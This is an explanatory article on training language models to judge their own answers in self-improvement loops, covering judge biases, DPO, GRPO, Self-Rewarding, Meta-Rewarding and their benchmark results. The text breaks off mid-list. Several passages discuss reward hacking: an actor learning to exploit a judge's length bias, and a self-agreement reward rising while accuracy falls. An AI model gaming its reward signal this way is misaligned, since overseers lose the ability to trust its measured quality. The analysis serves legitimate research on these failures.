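# Training a language model to judge as well as to answer in self-improvement loops

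## Models that grade their own answers (early 2024)

In a self-improvement loop, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, grades them, and trains on its own grades. The loop is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the assistant trains against the reward model's scores. The reward model normally stays frozen during that last stage. The human comparisons are expensive, and their quality limits what the assistant can learn from the reward model.

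Replacing the human graders with the model itself removes most of that expense, but the results then depend on how well the model grades. In 2024, researchers began to train models to grade as well as to answer. They wanted to know whether a model's judgments can improve without human labels, and whether better judging leads to better answers. One model often does both jobs, so the literature names the roles separately. The model is the *actor* when it answers prompts (reinforcement learning papers call it the policy) and the *judge* when it assesses answers.

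### Language models as judges

The practice is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A judge is an ordinary language model prompted to give an assessment. It usually writes some reasoning and then a *verdict*, which is either a score or a choice; the two together make up the *judgment*. The model scores a single answer in *pointwise* judging and picks the better of two in *pairwise* judging. Pairwise judging picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

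They also documented faults in the judges, including *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, they had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed the pair to several judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%, mostly because it kept choosing whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. The standard remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only when the verdicts agree. Position-consistent accuracy applies the same rule to scoring the judge, counting a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders.

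*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer text. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and pasted the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer as better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Some models seemed to favour their own answers when judging (self-enhancement bias), though the 2023 data were too limited to settle the question. GPT-4 was also poor at marking mathematics. In 20 trials, covering ten questions with the answers to each shown in two orders, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. With a reference solution in the prompt, that fell to 3. When asked directly, GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it had misjudged, so skill at answering does not automatically carry over to judging.

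These faults persist in newer models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias in judges that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's model may fail on another's.

### The benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks that recur in this work grade answers, and two grade judges:

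- AlpacaEval 2 measures how strongly a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, over 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot.
- Arena-Hard, introduced by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, makes the same kind of comparison on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models.
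- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, measures how often a reward model or judge scores the verified better answer above the worse one, across chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning.
- JudgeBench, from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, in both orders, on 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

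Both answer benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, so they inherit its biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the same two prompts score 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

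Benchmarks for judge models become outdated quickly. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on JudgeBench in 2024, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores as high as 93.5%. RewardBench has a harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

### Turning grades into training

A *preference pair* consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the work of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For any output $y$ to an input $x$, the method first measures how far training has shifted the output's probability:

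$$\Delta_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x, y_w) - \Delta_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ is the chosen output, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

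The shift $\Delta_\theta$ is positive if training has raised an output's probability and negative if training has lowered it. The loss falls as the chosen output's shift increases relative to the rejected output's. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update. The loss ignores the gap between the two scores, so it treats a pair scored 4.3 and 4.0 the same way as a pair scored 5 and 1.

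Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from numerical rewards. For one input the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The *advantage* of output $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Suppose four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first output has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward there is nothing to learn from, because every output sits exactly at the average.

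Either method can train a judge as well as an actor. For a judge, the input is a prompt and the answer or answers to assess, and the output is a judgment. Neither formula includes a check that the label or reward is correct.

### One round of Self-Rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the loop that later work tried to fix. They used a single model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to judge them.

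The loop starts from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked responses to prompts. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the raw model on 3,200 of the top-ranked examples to teach it to answer, and on a second set, called Evaluation Fine-Tuning (EFT) data, to teach it to judge. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgments, so they used a model trained only on the 3,200 examples to write them, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. They kept a judgment only where the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. Because so many responses scored 4, they also discarded some of those examples. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

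The model that results, $M_1$, then goes through a round of self-training:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The actor samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model, now as judge, scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The best-scoring and worst-scoring answers form a preference pair. If they tie, the prompt yields no pair.
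5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which starts the next round.

The scoring prompt tells the judge to add one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expert quality. Before any EFT training, the judge agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs using this prompt, but only 26.6% using another five-point prompt that described each score as a category of quality.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, without length control, rose from 9.94% for $M_1$ to 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. Over the same rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Length alone can change scores on this benchmark substantially, so some of the gain is probably due to verbosity, a possibility Yuan and colleagues raised. They also compared answers blind on 50 prompts and found the same upward trend, though human readers also tend to prefer long answers. Performance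 on mathematics and logical reasoning improved little.

Judging improved as well, although the self-training rounds contained only answers:

| Model | Training data added | Agreement with human rankings | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| $M_1$ | EFT data | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| $M_2$ | First round of answer pairs | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| $M_3$ | Second round of answer pairs | 81.7% | 0.349 |

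Yuan and colleagues argue that judging is a kind of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at judging. That is plausible, but the table gives it modest support. Of the 16.6 points gained in agreement, 13.6 came from the EFT data, which rests on human rankings, and 3.0 from the two rounds of self-training. Steps of one or two points are small for a test set of 541 examples, even if the correlation also rose. The test also used human-written responses from the same dataset as the EFT data. In the loop, the judge has to rank four answers from its own model, which differ from each other in other ways than human-written responses do.

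### The trouble with an untrained judge

The conference version of the paper added a fourth round, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 22.97%. Yuan and colleagues noted that the gains were shrinking, from 5.44 points to 5.06 to 2.53, and looked likely to stop. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), the follow-up that also trained the judge, attributed the slowdown to the objective, which rewards the model for better answers but not for better judgments. If the model's judging does not improve, the actor may stop improving or learn to exploit the judge, a failure known as reward hacking.

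The loop stalls because, as answers improve, more of them score near the top of a five-point scale. Ties become common, and tied answers produce no preference pairs. When scores do differ, the difference may be noise left after averaging three samples. DPO trains on these noisy pairs the same way it trains on clear ones, so the actor learns from labels that are close to random.

Training can exploit even a slight bias in the judge if the bias is consistent. If the judge slightly favours long answers, the longer answer wins somewhat more often than it should, and DPO makes long answers more likely. The next round then starts from longer answers with the same bias. The growth in length across the three models fits that pattern.

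None of this proves that the judge was the bottleneck. Yuan and colleagues thought that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, and a model with fixed knowledge would also show shrinking gains, however good its judge. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training the judge and holding the rest constant. The same concern applied to separate reward models. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for a policy that has since been trained further, and tried retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in.

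### Three sources of signal for judgments

Training a judge requires a way to tell good judgments from bad ones. Without new human preferences, that signal can come from three sources.

Having the model assess its own judgments takes the fewest resources. Meta-Rewarding does this with a prompt that shows the model two of its judgments of the same answer and asks which is more accurate. The method works for any request, including those for poems or advice. However, the same model produces both the judgments and the assessment of them, so a bias in one may well be present in the other.

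A second source is the *constructed pair*, in which the better answer is known from how the pair was made. In some of RewardBench's test pairs, the rejected answer is a polished response to a slightly different prompt, so nobody has to rank the two answers. The same method can produce training data, since any judgment that picks the wrong answer is a bad judgment. However, the label is wrong if the construction fails to make one answer better, and a judge might learn to recognize signs of how the pairs were made without learning much about quality.

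Tasks with checkable answers give the most reliable signal. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench by sampling several answers to each hard question from GPT-4o, checking them automatically, and keeping only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is correct. Training on such pairs can use a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, which suits GRPO. Automatic checkers exist for mathematics and code, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot. A reward based only on the verdict also gives full credit to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons.

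*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys reward sources in general and describes the same tradeoff. Rewards that depend less on independent evidence are more exposed to correlated errors and exploitation.

### What "no human labels" leaves in place

In this literature, "no human labels" usually means that nobody ranks or scores outputs for the training run in question. Methods described this way can still use a lot of human input, and the amount can vary widely between them.

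The starting model is the largest source of human input. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a method that needs no extra human data, but the method starts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and then fine-tunes it on evaluation fine-tuning (EFT) data that includes human rankings. Much of what such a judge appears to learn about good answers may have been in the model from the start.

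Prompts are another source of human input. In Self-Rewarding, a model wrote the new prompts, but it imitated human-written examples from Open Assistant. Reference answers matter most for checkable tasks, because someone wrote the exam key or the unit tests even if no one read the model's output.

Selecting checkpoints and prompts is the least visible input to the loop. During DPO training, Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Claude 2, an outside model from Anthropic, to compare its answers with the previous checkpoint's on 253 validation prompts and decide when to stop. They also tried several scoring prompts and kept the one that best matched human rankings. These choices contribute no gradient, but they still bring in outside judgment. A benchmark used to pick the best checkpoint is also no longer a clean test of that checkpoint.

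## How Meta-Rewarding trains a model to judge its own judgments (July 2024)

Self-Rewarding trains only on pairs of answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Tianhao Wu and colleagues at Meta, Berkeley and New York University also trained on pairs of judgments. They gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which reads two of the model's judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The better and worse judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs alongside the pairs of answers.

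The same model serves as actor, judge and meta-judge, with a different prompt for each role, so training it for one role also affects the others. Wu and colleagues expected a more accurate judge to label answers better, and training on better labels to improve the actor. The meta-judge has no training data of its own, so it changes only because it shares weights with the other two roles, and nothing in the loop directly trains it to be more accurate.

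### Pairs of answers

Each round starts with 5,000 prompts. The actor samples seven answers to each prompt, with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95 (settings that control how much the samples vary). The judge then scores each answer 11 times with the same settings. This produces 35,000 answers, minus a few duplicates, and about 385,000 judgments.

The judge prompt is the one from Self-Rewarding, which asks for a justification of up to 100 words and then a line with the total. A script reads off the score and discards any judgment that has no readable score or leaves the five-point scale. The answer's score is the average of the rest:

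$$S_k = \frac{1}{|V_k|}\sum_{i \in V_k} s_k^i$$

Here $s_k^i$ is the score that judgment $i$ gives to answer $k$, and $V_k$ is the set of valid judgments of that answer.

Yuan and colleagues had used four answers and three judgments. Because each score is a whole number, averaging 11 judgments instead of three gives steps of an eleventh of a point rather than a third, so exact ties are less common. It also cuts random noise nearly in half, if the errors are independent. Wu and colleagues stopped at 11 because larger numbers gave a similar or worse correlation with human judgments in early experiments. Human labels therefore helped set the method's parameters, although the four rounds of training used none.

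Self-Rewarding simply paired the best-scoring answer with the worst, and its answers grew longer each round. Meta-Rewarding instead treats answers with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. A parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, defines a top tier and a bottom tier for each prompt:

$$\text{top: } S_k \ge (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min} \qquad\quad \text{bottom: } S_k \le (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\,S_{\max}$$

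$S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores among the answers to that prompt. The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the Self-Rewarding rule.

Suppose the seven scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top tier starts at 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.4, and the bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.2. With some invented lengths, the selection looks like this:

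| Answer | Score | Length in characters | Tier | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Top | |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 | Top | |
| C | 4.5 | 1,700 | Top | Chosen |
| D | 4.3 | 1,500 | Neither | |
| E | 4.1 | 2,300 | Bottom | Rejected |
| F | 4.0 | 1,900 | Bottom | |
| G | 3.8 | 1,400 | Bottom | |

Without length control, the pair would be A and G, and the chosen answer would be 1,200 characters longer than the rejected one. With length control, the pair is C and E, and the chosen answer is 600 characters shorter. But the score difference also shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, so the label is more likely to be wrong.

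The distance between the two tiers is $(1-2\rho)(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$, or 0.2 in this example. It reaches zero at $\rho = 0.5$, and above that the tiers overlap, so a chosen answer can score lower than the rejected one. The tiers also depend on the spread of scores for each prompt. If all seven answers score between 4.7 and 4.8, the rule divides a range of 0.1, which may be mostly noise, and the resulting pair teaches the model little except to be brief.

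### Pairs of judgments

To train the judge, the method keeps only the answer with the most varied scores for each prompt, breaking ties at random. An answer with six 5s and five 3s has a variance of about 1, while one with eleven 4s has a variance of 0. Judgments that give the same answer different scores cannot all be right, so some are probably better than others.

The meta-judge prompt contains the user's question, the answer, the five-point rubric and two of the judgments, labelled A and B. The meta-judge has to decide which judgment is more accurate according to the rubric and explain why. The instructions mention whether a judgment adheres to the rubric, evaluates the answer accurately and applies the criteria consistently. The output has to end by naming A or B as the winner. The prompt includes no reference answer, so the meta-judge has to rely on what the model already knows.

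Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders to counter position bias. This takes 110 comparisons per prompt and up to 550,000 per round, more than the number of judgments the judge writes. The comparisons for each prompt produce at most one preference pair.

A tie, or an output that the script cannot read, counts as a win for neither judgment. The next step is to count all wins by position and give wins in the favoured position less weight:

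$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}{\text{win}_{1\text{st}} + \text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{win}_{1\text{st}}}{\text{win}_{1\text{st}} + \text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}$$

If 60% of all wins go to the judgment that comes first, a win in first position counts 0.4 and a win in second position counts 0.6. The two weights always add up to 1. A matrix $B$ then collects the weighted wins of each judgment over each other judgment:

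$$B_{mn} = \omega_1 F_{mn} + \omega_2 L_{mn}$$

Here $F_{mn}$ is 1 if judgment $m$ beat judgment $n$ when $m$ came first in the prompt, and $L_{mn}$ is 1 if $m$ beat $n$ when $m$ came second. Each is 0 otherwise.

### Elo scores from the comparisons

The matrix records contests between pairs, and the method needs a single ranking. Wu and colleagues obtained one by fitting Elo scores, named after the rating system used in chess. Each judgment $m$ gets a score $\varepsilon_m$, and the model behind the fit assumes that $m$ beats $n$ with probability

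$$\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the observed wins most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

Only differences between scores matter, so an implementation can fix their sum at zero. Gradient ascent is enough to solve the problem. The gradient for judgment $m$ is

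$$\sum_{n \ne m} \Big[ B_{mn} - (B_{mn}+B_{nm})\,\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n) \Big]$$

which is the weighted wins that $m$ actually has, minus the number that the current scores predict. At the solution the two are equal for every judgment.

The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one, with ties again broken at random. DPO then trains the model on this pair, using the judge prompt, which contains the question and the answer, as input. This makes both the reasoning and the score in the chosen judgment more likely. Two judgments that give the answer the same score can also form a pair, and the model then learns only from the difference in their reasoning.

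Wu and colleagues found that the meta-judge tended to choose longer judgments. Swapping the order of the two judgments doesn't correct this, so they dropped any pair whose chosen judgment exceeded a length limit. This controls length less precisely than the tiers used for answers, because a chosen judgment under the limit can still be longer than the rejected one.

### An example with three judgments

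Suppose the weights for the round are $\omega_1 = 0.4$ and $\omega_2 = 0.6$, and one answer has three judgments. In both orders, judgment 1 beats judgment 2 and judgment 2 beats judgment 3. When the meta-judge compares judgments 1 and 3, it picks whichever comes first.

A judgment that wins in both orders collects 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so $B_{12} = 1$ and $B_{23} = 1$, while $B_{21}$ and $B_{32}$ are 0. In the contest between 1 and 3, each wins once from first position and collects 0.4:

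| | Over 1 | Over 2 | Over 3 | Total weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment 1 | – | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Judgment 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 |
| Judgment 3 | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The pattern is symmetrical around judgment 2, so the scores have the form $a$, 0 and $-a$. For judgment 1, predicted wins must equal the actual 1.4. Its contests with judgment 2 carry a total weight of 1 and those with judgment 3 a total weight of 0.8, which gives

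$$\sigma(a) + 0.8\,\sigma(2a) = 1.4$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.91$, since $\sigma(0.91) \approx 0.71$ and $0.8\,\sigma(1.82) \approx 0.69$. The fitted scores are about +0.91, 0 and −0.91. Judgment 1 becomes the chosen output and judgment 3 the rejected one because of their results against judgment 2, although the meta-judge never consistently preferred 1 to 3.

### What the position weights do

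It would be easy to assume that the weights settle split results in favour of the judgment that won from the harder position. The formula rules that out. If each judgment wins when it comes first, then $B_{mn} = \omega_1$ and $B_{nm} = \omega_1$. If each wins when it comes second, both entries are $\omega_2$. Either way the two sides receive the same amount. With $d = \varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n$ and $\omega$ for whichever weight applies, a split adds this to the log-likelihood:

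$$\omega\,\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

The expression is largest at $d = 0$ for any value of $\omega$, so a split brings the two scores closer together, and the weight determines how strongly. A consistent win always counts 1, because the weights add up to 1. In the example, equal weights of 0.5 would give scores of about ±0.76, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give about ±1.51, with the order unchanged. With more judgments and an irregular pattern of results, changing the weights can alter the overall ranking, but only by changing how much each split counts relative to the other contests. The weights also determine how much a win counts when the script can read only one of the two outputs.

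Most of the protection against position bias thus comes from asking in both orders. The weighting makes splits in the common direction, which mostly reflect the bias, count for less than splits in the other direction, but it cannot recover a preference that is absent from the meta-judge's choices. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment in all 110 comparisons for some answer, every score is equal, and random tie-breaking produces a pair with a meaningless label. Discarding such cases would be better.

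The opposite case is also a problem. If judgment 1 in the example had also beaten judgment 3 in both orders, the fit would have no finite solution, because the likelihood would keep rising as the scores moved apart. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the condition for avoiding this: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. With 11 judgments, a single unbeaten one is enough to violate it. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) offers a simple fix, adding two imaginary games for every item, one won and one lost. For Meta-Rewarding, that means adding $\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m) + \log\sigma(-\varepsilon_m)$ to the sum for each judgment, as if each had played an opponent with a score of zero, which keeps the scores finite. Since Meta-Rewarding uses only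 the top and bottom judgments, the fix will often leave the selected pair unchanged.

### Four rounds, two with judge training

The loop starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the EFT data from Self-Rewarding. Wu and colleagues left out the human-written answers that Yuan and colleagues had also used, because the model could already follow instructions. The prompts came from a pool of 20,000 that Llama 2-Chat 70B had written for Self-Rewarding.

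In each round, the current model generates the answers, judgments and comparisons, and DPO then trains that same model on the resulting pairs:

| Round | Starts from | Training pairs | $\rho$ | Limit on chosen judgments | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned model | Answers and judgments | 0 | 1,100 | Epoch 6 |
| 2 | $M_1$ | Answers and judgments | 0.32 | 1,000 | Epoch 4 |
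| 3 | $M_2$ | Answers only | 0.32 | – | Epoch 2 |
| 4 | $M_3$ | Answers only | 0.4 | – | Epoch 2 |

The limits on judgments are apparently measured in characters, as they are for answers. Round 1 has no tiers, but it drops pairs whose chosen answer is longer than 2,500 characters.

Judge training stops after the second round. Position bias in the meta-judge persisted despite the corrections and, according to Wu and colleagues, held back further improvement in the third round. The judge still changes after its training stops, because DPO on answers updates the weights it shares with the actor. Rounds 3 and 4 are therefore close to Self-Rewarding with length control, starting from a model whose judge has had two rounds of training.

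Each DPO run lasted ten epochs, or passes through the data, with $\beta = 0.1$, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on a cosine schedule. The initial fine-tuning used the same batch size and number of epochs, and Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint from epoch 5. They list its learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times lower than for DPO. Self-Rewarding used a higher rate for fine-tuning (5.5 × 10⁻⁶) than for DPO (1 × 10⁻⁶), so anyone who reimplements Meta-Rewarding should check that fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁸ has any effect.

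### Why agreement need not mean accuracy

Every label in this loop comes from agreement among the model's own judgments, either across 11 scores of one answer or across repeated comparisons of two judgments. If an answer gives the wrong date for a treaty, the model might miss the mistake in eight judgments and award 5 points, but notice it in the other three and award 3. The average would be 4.45, and more samples from the same judge would barely change it.

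Unlike averaging, the meta-judge compares judgments side by side, so a model that usually misses the wrong date may recognise it once a judgment points it out. One of the three dissenting judgments would then win, and DPO would make judgments of that kind more common. This is the main reason to think that a model can improve its judging without outside help. But if the model has not learned the correct date, it has no basis for preferring the dissenting judgments. It may choose by confidence, length or the number of points awarded. The mistaken judgments may then win in both orders, with full weight, and training would make the judge more likely to repeat the error.

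The rule for selecting answers adds to the difficulty because it picks the answers whose scores from the judge varied most, and the same model may be least dependable as a meta-judge on those answers. The training is also least likely to correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently. If all 11 judgments give an answer the same wrong score, the variance is zero, so the answer reaches the meta-judge only if the scores for every other answer to that prompt are unanimous too.

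Later measurements suggest that shared errors are common. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs, errors across repeated samples had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

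A standard formula, which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied to judges, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgments and $c$ is the average correlation between their errors. At $c = 0.94$, 11 judgments are equivalent to about 1.06 independent ones, and at $c = 0.66$, to about 1.4. Wu and colleagues used a different model, a higher temperature and scores instead of choices, so the correlation in their loop may well have been lower. Still, taking 11 samples probably reduces noise much less than it would if the errors were independent. Using different models only partly helps. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and found a correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which makes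 them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Consistency is no better as a guide. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but were strongly biased by position. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes repeatable verdicts easier to get, but a judge that always picks the first item is perfectly consistent at any temperature.

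Training on self-agreement can make matters worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a simpler loop for problems with definite answers, in which a model earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the most common one among its own samples. If a share $p$ of the samples already has that answer, fully optimising the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the current model, raises the share to

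$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a share of 60% becomes 80%. The formula does not take into account whether the answer is correct. He and colleagues proved that the share approaches 100% over repeated updates, as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. In their experiments, a small Qwen3 model trained this way at first matched one trained on the true answers, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

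The analysis by He and colleagues excludes self-rewarding methods, and their theorem does not transfer directly because a meta-judge can side with a minority of the judgments. How far the same process operates in Meta-Rewarding depends on how often the meta-judge overrules the judge's usual view and whether it is right when it does. Finding out requires labels from outside the loop, and Wu and colleagues used human rankings and GPT-4's verdicts.

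## What Meta-Rewarding's results show

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measures what judge training adds by comparing Meta-Rewarding with a Self-Rewarding baseline. The baseline starts from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also has some length control, but it trains only on pairs of answers. The difference between the two runs is the evidence for the meta-judge, because the total gain over the original model also includes the effects of the initial fine-tuning and four rounds of training on answers.

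### The answers

| | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.92% | 22.92% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After fine-tuning on EFT data | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
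| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

On AlpacaEval, Meta-Rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate by 16.52 points over the original model, while the average answer grew only from 1,899 characters to 2,003. The baseline, which was not trained on pairs of judgments, gained 12.57 points, about three quarters as much. Part of the total gain may also be an artefact of formatting. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the original model themselves, it scored 24.57%, which they attribute to a different inference template.

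With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the errors in the two win rates were independent, the final gap of 3.95 points would have a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 8.7. Both models answered the same prompts, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 7.3, just above zero. These intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Each method has one reported run, so the results don't show how much the gap would change if the training were repeated.

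Oddly, the gap was also widest two rounds after judge training ended. It was 2.28 points after round 2, the last round with that training, then fell to 0.58 in round 3 and rose to 3.95 in round 4.

Arena-Hard gives weaker support. Meta-Rewarding's final score is 29.1% (95% interval 26.8% to 31.2%), and the baseline's is 27.3% (25.3% to 29.5%). The baseline was ahead in round 3. Meta-Rewarding gained 8.5 points over the original model, but 3.6 of those came from the initial fine-tuning, which used data based on human rankings.

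Wu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 scores answers out of 10 in two-turn conversations. All of the training prompts had a single turn, so the second turn tests whether training made the model worse at follow-up turns. Meta-Rewarding's first-turn score rose from 8.319 to 8.738. Its second-turn score fell from 7.911 to 7.595 in round 2, then recovered to 7.838 by the end. The baseline ended at 8.381 on the first turn and 7.675 on the second. Its overall score was slightly below the original model's, while Meta-Rewarding's was slightly above.

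Meta-Rewarding improved on the original model in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval questions, though only slightly in travel and mathematics. An average category has about 45 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but the weak result in mathematics matches what Yuan and colleagues found with Self-Rewarding. All three benchmarks use a GPT-4 model as judge, so none of this evidence comes from human readers.

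### The judgments

There are three tests of the judge, and each compares its average scores with someone else's preferences:

- **Human rankings.** The judge scores 580 responses to 190 Open Assistant prompts, which people had already ranked.
- **Pairs chosen by GPT-4.** The original Llama model writes two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compares them in both orders. The test keeps the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict twice.
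- **Self-chosen pairs.** The original model writes seven answers, the judge under test picks its highest and lowest scorers, and GPT-4 says which of the two is better.

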